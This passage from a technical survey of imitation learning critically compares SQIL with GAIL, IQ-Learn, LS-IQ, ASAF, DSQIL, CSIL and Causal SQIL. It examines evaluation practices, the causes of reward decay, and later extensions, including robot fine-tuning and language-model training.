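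For continuous control, Reddy and colleagues report that SQIL outperformed behavioral cloning and performed about as well as GAIL on the MuJoCo humanoid and half-cheetah. This comparison is much less controlled. They took the cloning and GAIL scores from results OpenAI published with its Baselines code in 2017. The GAIL implementation in those results used an older reinforcement learning algorithm than SAC, which SQIL used. They also scored SQIL by its best 10 consecutive training episodes.

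Picking the best stretch of episodes raises a score even if the policy never improves. Suppose an agent's episodes average 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000. The average of 10 episodes then has a standard deviation of about 316, and the best of 100 separate groups of 10 will average about 4,800. The experiment shows that SQIL can learn these tasks with SAC, but not that it performs as well as GAIL.

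### SQIL as a baseline for IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues found SQIL much weaker when they compared it with IQ-Learn offline, with no access to the environment, on CartPole, Acrobot (a swinging two-link arm) and Lunar Lander. They called it "not competitive" and gave no scores. The data were very sparse: they used 1 to 15 demonstrations and kept only every 20th step, or every fifth in Lunar Lander.

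SQIL's loss makes a poor offline result likely. Without agent data, only the expert term remains, and it is minimized when the Q-function implies a reward of 1 on every expert transition. If the demonstrations contain no episode endings, a constant Q-function meets this condition exactly. With two actions and γ = 0.99, the constant is (1 + 0.99 log 2)/0.01, or about 169. The loss is then zero, but the policy chooses actions at random. IQ-Learn's offline loss still contains the behavioral cloning term, which a random policy does not minimize.

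Training doesn't have to end at this useless solution. In the Lunar Lander ablation, SQIL without agent data still succeeded 87 percent of the time from the usual start, although it had 100 complete demonstrations and its score came from its best stretch of training. SQIL was not designed for offline learning, so failure there is weak evidence of how it performs when it can interact with the environment.

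Garg and colleagues also left SQIL out of their single-demonstration MuJoCo results, again because it was not competitive.

| Task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

A method could fall slightly short of GAIL on Hopper and still be close to the expert, but GAIL almost completely failed on the humanoid. Without SQIL's numbers, there is no way to tell whether SQIL was somewhat behind or did not learn at all.

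The Atari comparison is more informative. Garg and colleagues used 20 demonstrations, as Reddy and colleagues had, and ran SQIL from its original public code. They report that IQ-Learn scored 3 to 7 times as high as earlier methods such as SQIL, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. IQ-Learn scored roughly 0.85 to 0.98 on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, so SQIL would have scored between about 0.12 and 0.33. GAIL stayed near random play even after a million steps.

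These figures are consistent with the original ranking, since SQIL can beat both behavioral cloning and GAIL and still perform far below the expert. They also show that the ranking is a poor measure of absolute performance.

Temperature may explain part of the gap between SQIL and IQ-Learn. IQ-Learn used a temperature of 0.0001 on Atari, while SQIL's equations use 1. Suppose one of six actions is right, and each of the others loses the agent about two steps of expert-like reward, which makes its Q-value lower by 1. The agent then chooses the right action only 35 percent of the time at temperature 1, but almost always at 0.0001. Garg and colleagues report tuning the temperature for IQ-Learn but do not mention tuning it for SQIL, so the comparison may reflect the settings as much as the loss functions.

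### What the reward correlations measure

In the same paper's Hopper test, the correlation between learned reward and episodes' true reward was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. A linear fit to the learned reward would therefore explain 98, 81 and 52 percent of the variation in true reward (the squares of the correlations). IQ-Learn had 10 demonstrations in this test.

SQIL's figure of 0.72 is lower, but some of it may reflect episode length. A constant positive reward would also correlate with the true reward on Hopper, because its total depends only on how long the robot stays upright, and robots that stay upright longer usually score more. Hopper is also not typical for IQ-Learn, whose correlation was 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. Garg and colleagues give SQIL's correlation only for Hopper.

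### SQIL in the LS-IQ experiments

Al-Hafez and colleagues ran SQIL, GAIL, IQ-Learn and LS-IQ in one software framework, which removes many of the differences between implementations. They checked that their versions performed about as well as the originals, then trained each method with 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations on five MuJoCo robots, using five seeds. They report that LS-IQ matched or outperformed every baseline, including SQIL.

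The comparison was less even in tuning than in software. Al-Hafez and colleagues adjusted LS-IQ's temperature and penalty weight for each robot. For the baselines, they used the original settings where these existed and searched for settings on new tasks. Reddy and colleagues had tested SQIL on only two of the five robots.

The demonstrations in the LS-IQ paper also came from much better experts than in some earlier work. Its HalfCheetah expert scored 12,329, compared with 5,098 in Garg and colleagues' IQ-Learn paper, and its Ant expert scored 6,399, compared with 4,700. A normalized score of 0.5 on HalfCheetah in the LS-IQ paper is therefore a higher reward than a perfect score in the IQ-Learn paper, and the faster gait may be harder to copy.

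The LS-IQ experiments also help explain why SQIL might become unstable. Standard SQIL neither limits its Q-value targets nor caps the entropy bonus on expert states. In the humanoid ablation described earlier, Q-values exploded once the targets had no limits. Al-Hafez and colleagues also had to cap the entropy bonus on expert states, because training the actor on a small, fixed set of demonstrations distorted the bonus. The cap mattered most on the humanoid, which needed a high temperature.

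### The decline observed by Barde and colleagues

*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest report of a late decline. The paper introduces ASAF, which trains a discriminator that contains the policy and so needs no separate reinforcement learning step. It compares ASAF with SQIL, GAIL and AIRL, an adversarial method related to GAIL, on six small control tasks with 10 demonstrations each.

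"Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting" compared its method, ASAF, with three baselines. For each method and task, it tested 50 random hyperparameter settings on three seeds for 500 episodes, then retrained the best setting on ten new seeds for twice as long to reveal unstable learning. ASAF reached the expert's level and stayed there. The baselines' performance occasionally dropped, and the drops were particularly severe on tasks with continuous actions. On four MuJoCo robots with 25 demonstrations, SQIL was even more unstable.

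Barde and colleagues also tested all the methods on Pommerman, a game in which the agent must trap an opponent with bombs. Even behavioral cloning outperformed SQIL, GAIL and AIRL. SQIL may have had an early advantage that later disappeared, which would not show in one of their measures, the average over the last 20 percent of training. SQIL's bias toward long episodes may also have hurt its performance, since winning ends the game.

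### Whether reward decay explains the decline

Barde and colleagues attribute SQIL's drops in performance to reward decay. They did not test this explanation, and the size of the decay makes it doubtful that decay is the only cause.

Their runs on the small tasks lasted about 1,000 episodes, and the buffer held a million transitions, so it would have kept most of the early data. Old data make the decay gradual, as in the earlier buffer example. If the agent shares no behavior with the expert for 250 episodes and then imitates it perfectly, with all episodes equally long, the effective reward for the expert's actions is 0.667 after 500 episodes and 0.571 after 1,000. That drop has the same effect on the policy as raising the temperature by 17 percent. In a single choice between two actions at temperature 1, it lowers the probability of the expert's action from 0.661 to 0.639, a decline too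 small and slow to look like a sudden drop.

The calculation assumes that Q averages the conflicting labels, as a table would. A neural network may instead learn to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's close copies of them, especially if there are few demonstrations to memorize. The recorded states then keep a reward near 1, while the states the agent visits have a reward near 0 whatever it does. The differences in Q between its actions shrink, and a good policy can fail. This would fit the earlier ablation by Sun and colleagues, in which training failed sooner with fewer demonstrations. The labels would still cause the decline, but through overfitting rather than the averaging that "reward decay" usually refers to.

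High learning rates could add to the problem. On five of the six small tasks, Barde and colleagues used a search to select SQIL's learning rate, which came out between 0.0027 and 0.062, roughly 9 to 200 times SAC's usual 0.0003. A search over short runs tends to select settings that learn quickly, and large steps make Q more sensitive to the random labels, which are noisiest once the agent imitates well. High learning rates cannot be the whole explanation either, because SQIL was less stable on the MuJoCo robots, where it used the same SAC settings that had trained the experts successfully.

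GAIL and AIRL also declined, although neither uses constant labels. Barde and colleagues attribute the decline of these two methods to their alternating training of reward and policy. All three methods train the agent on a reward that shifts as the agent changes, so this may cause some of the instability. Repeating the SQIL runs with a lower learning rate, and recording Q-values on the demonstrations and on the agent's own states, would help separate these causes.

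### Early stopping and best stretches

Barde and colleagues cite the SQIL paper for the claim that reward decay can make early stopping necessary. Reddy and colleagues, who wrote the SQIL paper, say only that decay does no harm if training stops once the loss has converged to a minimum. Their results could not have shown much decline in most tasks, either because λ_samp was too small for the reward to decay or because they reported only the best stretch of training.

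| Task | λ_samp | Effective reward for a perfect imitator | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 10⁻⁶ | 0.999999 | Best 100 consecutive episodes |
| Car Racing | 0.01 | 0.990 | 100 episodes after training |
| Humanoid and HalfCheetah | 1 | 0.5 | Best 10 consecutive episodes |
| Atari | 1 | 0.5 | Training curves |

In Lunar Lander, an agent that lands 90 percent of the time for 100 episodes and then never lands again gets the same score as one that keeps landing 90 percent of the time. Only the Atari experiments have both a substantial decay and a measure that would show its effects, but their curves average over 100 episodes, which smooths out brief drops.

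Reddy and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that requires monitoring only the loss. Barde and colleagues object that early stopping is impractical because an imitation learner has no true reward to monitor. Their objection holds for choosing the best-performing period of training, but not for this rule. However, the rule may stop training before the policy is at its best, because better imitation raises the lowest achievable loss. Barde and colleagues trained for a fixed time and did not test the rule.

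### Why the studies disagree

Two evaluations of SQIL on Lunar Lander differed in several ways. In the original paper, Reddy and colleagues used 100 demonstrations, down-weighted agent data with a λ_samp of one millionth, and reported results from the best stretch of training. Barde and colleagues used 10 demonstrations, sampled expert and agent data equally without down-weighting, and showed whole training runs. Each of these differences would make SQIL look better in the original paper, and no experiment varies them one at a time.

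The number of demonstrations probably matters a lot. Ciosek found that SQIL worked well on four MuJoCo robots with 16 expert episodes and less well with fewer, which is consistent with Garg and colleagues' poor result with one. The number of demonstrations does not explain the instability that Barde and colleagues saw with 25. Ciosek trained for 500,000 steps and did not report a late collapse, so the length of training or the SAC settings may explain the difference.

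Results also tend to match the interests of the researchers who ran the test. SQIL does well in the paper that introduced it and in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, which builds a new method on it. It does poorly in most papers that use it as a baseline for a competing method, where it is often tuned less. Ciosek's comparison is therefore useful evidence in SQIL's favor, because the paper proposed a rival method but found the two about equally good with enough demonstrations.

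## Methods that change or supplement the constant reward

SQIL gives the agent's steps a reward of 0 even when they match the expert's. Some later methods add a learned bonus for such steps or replace the constant rewards with a reward computed from a cloned policy. Others keep the constant rewards and combine them with a task reward or different inputs.

### Adding a discriminator

In *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*, Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane add a GAIL-style discriminator to SQIL. Their method, DSQIL, uses the discriminator's output D(s,a), the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, to set the rewards:

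- expert transitions: 1/2 + D(s,a)/2
- agent transitions: D(s,a)/2

The extra 1/2 for the expert comes from completing the square, as SQIL's constant reward does. Furuyama and colleagues argue that a reward of 0 for expert-like behavior may act as noise in training, and that the discriminator should reduce this problem.

The rule does reduce noise, but it doesn't stop the reward from decaying. With equal sampling and the best possible discriminator, a fraction D of the labels at a state-action pair come from the expert. The average label is then

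D(1/2 + D/2) + (1−D)(D/2) = D,

which is SQIL's effective reward at λ_samp = 1. In the idealized case with a table of Q-values, the two methods therefore have the same fixed point. But DSQIL's two labels differ by only 1/2, so their variance is a quarter of SQIL's. In the earlier example with a step size of 0.1, the standard deviation of the Q-value near convergence falls from 0.115 to 0.057.

The discriminator could help more if the Q-network overfits to the demonstrations, which, as noted earlier, may cause SQIL's late decline. Under DSQIL, an agent step that closely matches the expert's, with D = 1/2, still receives a reward of 0.25, while a step unlike the expert's receives almost none. This advantage disappears if the discriminator also memorizes the demonstrations, because D is then 1 on expert data and 0 on agent data, and the rewards are the same as SQIL's.

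Furuyama and colleagues tested DSQIL on three simulated robots with 2 to 32 demonstrations and 500 training episodes. The differences were largest on HalfCheetah, where the average scores over 50 test episodes were:

| Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | SQIL | DSQIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 382 ± 334 | 114 ± 104 | 99 ± 103 |
| 4 | 599 ± 307 | 144 ± 115 | 1,608 ± 683 |
| 8 | 2,622 ± 342 | 1,874 ± 2,151 | 4,515 ± 290 |
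| 16 | 3,228 ± 671 | 4,361 ± 87 | 4,499 ± 105 |
| 32 | 3,351 ± 491 | 4,637 ± 162 | 4,714 ± 69 |

Furuyama and colleagues write that DSQIL beats SQIL on HalfCheetah regardless of the amount of expert data, but with two demonstrations both methods failed and SQIL scored slightly higher. On Walker2d with two demonstrations, DSQIL scored much higher, 3,521 to 2,112. With 16 or more, the two methods were close on all three robots. SQIL learned faster on Hopper and Walker2d with 32 demonstrations, which the researchers attribute to the time needed to train DSQIL's discriminator. DSQIL therefore seems most useful when demonstrations are scarce, though two were too few on HalfCheetah.

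### A reward from the cloned policy

In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Joe Watson, Sandy Huang and Nicolas Heess present CSIL, which first clones the expert and then works out a reward for which the cloned policy is already optimal. The reward depends on the state and action, not on whether the expert or the agent collected them, so the agent can get it by imitating well.

The derivation inverts the soft policy update, which penalizes departures from a prior policy p(a|s). The prior is normally uniform over actions, in which case the penalty has the same effect on the policy as an entropy bonus.

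1. At temperature τ, the optimal policy is π(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ).
2. Solving for Q gives Q(s,a) = τ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s).
3. By the soft Bellman equation, the reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] = τ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].
4. The terms V(s) − γE[V(s')] change the level of Q in each state but not the optimal policy, so CSIL drops them. Putting the cloned policy π_BC in place of π leaves the "coherent" reward r(s,a) = τ log(π_BC(a|s)/p(a|s)).

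A policy π trained on this reward at the same temperature is also penalized by τ log(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) at each step. The prior p cancels, leaving an average net reward of −τ KL(π ‖ π_BC) in each state. This is 0 if π equals the cloned policy π_BC and negative otherwise, so the cloned policy is optimal.

But this means that reinforcement learning at temperature τ would leave the clone unchanged, including its mistakes. CSIL therefore fine-tunes at a lower temperature. In the earlier example, the expert always stays in state A and never visits state B. Suppose the clone stays in A with probability 0.9 and, having no data for B, returns from there half the time. With τ = 1, staying in A earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588, leaving A earns log(0.1/0.5) = −1.609, and both actions in B earn 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policies are:

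| Fine-tuning temperature | Probability of staying in A | Probability of returning from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.668 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

At lower temperatures, the agent learns to return to A, as it does under SQIL, even though the clone knew nothing about B.

A lower temperature also makes the policy more deterministic, which is a disadvantage if the expert randomizes. In the one-state example, if the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.8, a perfect clone does the same at the original temperature, but halving the temperature raises the probability to 0.941. CSIL therefore reproduces a randomizing expert exactly only when it does no fine-tuning.

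### How CSIL differs from regularized cloning

RBC and CSIL both combine cloning with reinforcement learning. RBC trains a single Q-function on both objectives at once, so the penalty on implied rewards can pull the policy away from the expert's actions. CSIL clones first, then trains a separate Q-function on the resulting reward. Unlike RBC's implied reward, this reward can be computed without the next state.

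RBC's penalty keeps the implied reward small, while Watson and colleagues penalize moving the policy's parameters away from their prior, which keeps the policy close to the prior where there are no demonstrations. They prove that a cloning objective with this penalty is a lower bound on an inverse reinforcement learning objective. They describe the result as evidence that regularized cloning shapes the reward usefully, but do not claim that the bound is tight.

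CSIL's reward is sensible only if the cloned policy returns to the prior in unfamiliar states, so that the log-ratio there is 0. Ordinary policy networks often predict extreme actions with high confidence in these states, which creates large, unjustified rewards. Watson and colleagues therefore use a network with a wide final layer of periodic functions, which makes its predictions revert to the prior away from the data. With standard networks, training was too unstable for them to finish the comparison.

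Even with the special network, CSIL adjusts the reward during training by raising it on expert data and lowering it on agent data. This step mattered most with few demonstrations. In practice, CSIL therefore still partly depends on the comparison between expert and agent that SQIL and GAIL rely on, although it starts from a much better reward.

### CSIL's results and its comparison with SQIL

Watson and colleagues report the clearest numbers, on two small problems with known dynamics. One has several goals and starting positions spread over the whole state space. The other has one start, one goal and one forbidden state. They trained each policy without wind, a random disturbance, and tested it with and without wind. Their "classifier" baseline uses a fixed reward that separates demonstrated state-action pairs from all others. They describe it as in the spirit of SQIL, but it is closer to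 Ciosek's indicator reward because a pair gets the same reward whether the expert or the learner visited it.

| Problem | Expert | Behavioral cloning | Classifier reward | IQ-Learn | CSIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several goals | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.244 | 0.257 |
| Several goals, wind | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| One goal | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| One goal, wind | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

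CSIL did best or tied for best among these imitators in every row, but the classifier reward did nearly as well. In small problems, a crude fixed reward recovers most of the expert's performance, even when wind pushes the agent off the demonstrated path.

Watson and colleagues compared CSIL with SQIL on simulated walking robots and on tasks for a robot hand with 27 degrees of freedom. They report that CSIL closely matched the best baseline on the standard walking tasks and matched or beat cloning on the hand tasks, where adversarial methods struggled. They plot SQIL's results without giving numbers in the text and comment that its simple reward "does not encourage stable convergence in practice".

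The comparison has some limitations. The summary plots use each method's best 25th-percentile return during training, so they would not show a late decline. CSIL's temperature was tuned over five values, while SQIL used SAC's automatic adjustment. SQIL was also not tested on the harder manipulation tasks, which had human demonstrations.

CSIL depends heavily on its behavioral cloning policy. On the full humanoid, cloning did poorly even with all 200 available demonstrations, and CSIL struggled too. But CSIL solved some complex control tasks from a single demonstration, even though the policy cloned from it was ineffective.

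Watson and colleagues also replaced CSIL's reward with the same constant for every transition. The agent learned Hopper but not Walker with a reward of +1, and with −1 it learned to lift an object but not to fit a square nut onto a peg. These constants contain no information about the expert beyond whether episodes should be long or short. But the agent still started from a cloned policy, so the test does not show that information about episode length is enough on its own to learn these tasks.

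### Fine-tuning a large robot model

In 2026, Scherer and colleagues used an improved version, CSIL++, to fine-tune pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot-control model. Updating its billions of parameters by reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, so they froze the model and averaged its actions with those of a small policy. This policy learned first by behavioral cloning and then from the coherent reward.

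CSIL++ matched or improved on pi-0.5 in all six simulated manipulation tasks and reached at least 90 percent success in five. In a threading task, success rose from 14 to 92 percent. It made little progress on a long nut-assembly task. On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track, it performed almost perfectly after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes. When pi-0.5 instead trained on 50,000 additional steps of expert demonstrations, it succeeded only about half the time.

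One baseline started with the same cloned policy and initial data as CSIL++, but used the task's own reward of −1 per step until success. In threading, it accumulated a regret of 4.83, compared with 1.04 for CSIL++, on a scale where 0 means constant success and 5 constant failure. The two methods also differed in how strongly they kept the policy near the clone, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. Scherer and colleagues did not test SQIL, so these results support learning a detailed reward from demonstrations but do not show that it beats SQIL's constant one. The researchers also warn that CSIL can reinforce flaws in the demonstrations, such as hesitation.

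### Combining imitation with a task

Sometimes the aim is to complete a task in a demonstrated style. Tan, Tian and Denoyer (2022), in *Regularized Soft Actor-Critic for Behavior Transfer Learning*, studied this in a Rabbids game at the game company Ubisoft. Their agent drove a car that had to hit another car in the opposite corner of the map. In the demonstration, the agent's car drove backward in circles in the lower half of the map. An agent that copied the whole demonstration would never reach its target.

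As a baseline, they gave SQIL an extra reward of 1 for hitting the target and a penalty of 0.01 for each step the agent spent in the upper half but far from the target. They tried 11 values for the reward on expert transitions. They measured style by the cross-entropy between the agent's policy and a policy that SQIL had learned from the demonstration alone, with lower values meaning a closer match. The table gives some of the results, averaged over ten episodes.

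| Imitation reward | Cross-entropy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | −0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.43 | −0.43 |

With no imitation reward, the agent hit the target but ignored the demonstrated style. It completed the task in that style only at 0.1, and from 0.2 upward it failed at the task.

The scales conflict because the agent earns the task reward once, while the value of imitation adds up over many steps. Suppose hitting the target earns 1 and ends the episode, the agent could instead circle for 15 more steps, and good imitation has reduced the effective reward per step to half the constant. Without discounting, circling is worth 0.75 if the constant is 0.1 and 1.5 if it is 0.2. If the agent could circle for 150 steps, the constant would have to be below about 0.013 for the hit to be worth more. The right constant therefore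 depends on the episode length and the discount factor.

Imitation counts for about twice as much relative to the task early in training, before the imitation reward decays. A constant of 0.1 also weakens imitation relative to the entropy bonus, as much as raising the temperature tenfold would.

Tan and colleagues used a single random seed for every setting, so the exact threshold is uncertain. They also tried no values between 0 and 0.1, some of which might have worked. More generally, the constant gave little control over how closely the agent imitated. All ten positive values produced a cross-entropy between 1.43 and 1.48.

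Their own method limits the cross-entropy and adjusts the weight on imitation automatically. The weight rises when the agent strays too far from the demonstrated style and falls when it is close enough. In tests with limits of 1.5, 1.55 and 1.6, and five seeds for each, the agents completed the task and met the limit. Stricter limits lowered the total reward and took longer to meet. Adjusting the weight automatically removes the need to choose an imitation constant for the combined task, but the method still uses SQIL to learn the demonstrated style, so any errors in the SQIL policy carry over.

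### Constant demonstration rewards in recent work

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* builds directly on SQIL. Its method, Causal SQIL, keeps SQIL's reward labels, which the paper credits to Reddy and colleagues. It removes misleading inputs, such as the wind-affected compass, and adds a short history of the remaining inputs. The table gives success rates in the mazes described earlier, after the hidden conditions had changed.

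| Maze | Expert | SQIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9% | 0% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Both versions of SQIL earned similar returns during training, when the hidden conditions still matched the demonstrations, so the failure could not be detected from training returns. Cloning, GAIL and IQ-Learn also failed or nearly failed with the misleading inputs, so the constant reward was not the cause. The remedy requires knowing which variables influence which others. The length of the history also matters. In the large maze for the four-legged robot, both Q-learning methods collapsed when the history reached 100 steps.

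Other recent papers use the constant labels as a baseline. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) includes SQIL in a study of offline reinforcement learning. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) reports that SQIL and UDS, another method with labels of 0 and 1, do not work well on offline walking tasks with few demonstrations. The labels are less suitable for offline data because a large dataset may contain behavior that is as good as the expert's but still gets a reward of 0.

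In language-model training, several recent methods learn from demonstrations but use rewards that vary with the response. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a discriminator to distinguish expert responses from the model's own and uses log D as the reward. In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues prove that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is a special case of inverse Q-learning. They recover a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model, much as CSIL does from a cloned policy, and further training on this reward made the model better at following instructions. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) cites two papers that apply IQ-Learn to language models.

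These methods do not give demonstrations a constant reward. One of them, the discriminator method, can update the model on-policy. SQIL requires off-policy learning, so its labels would not work with some common ways of training language models.
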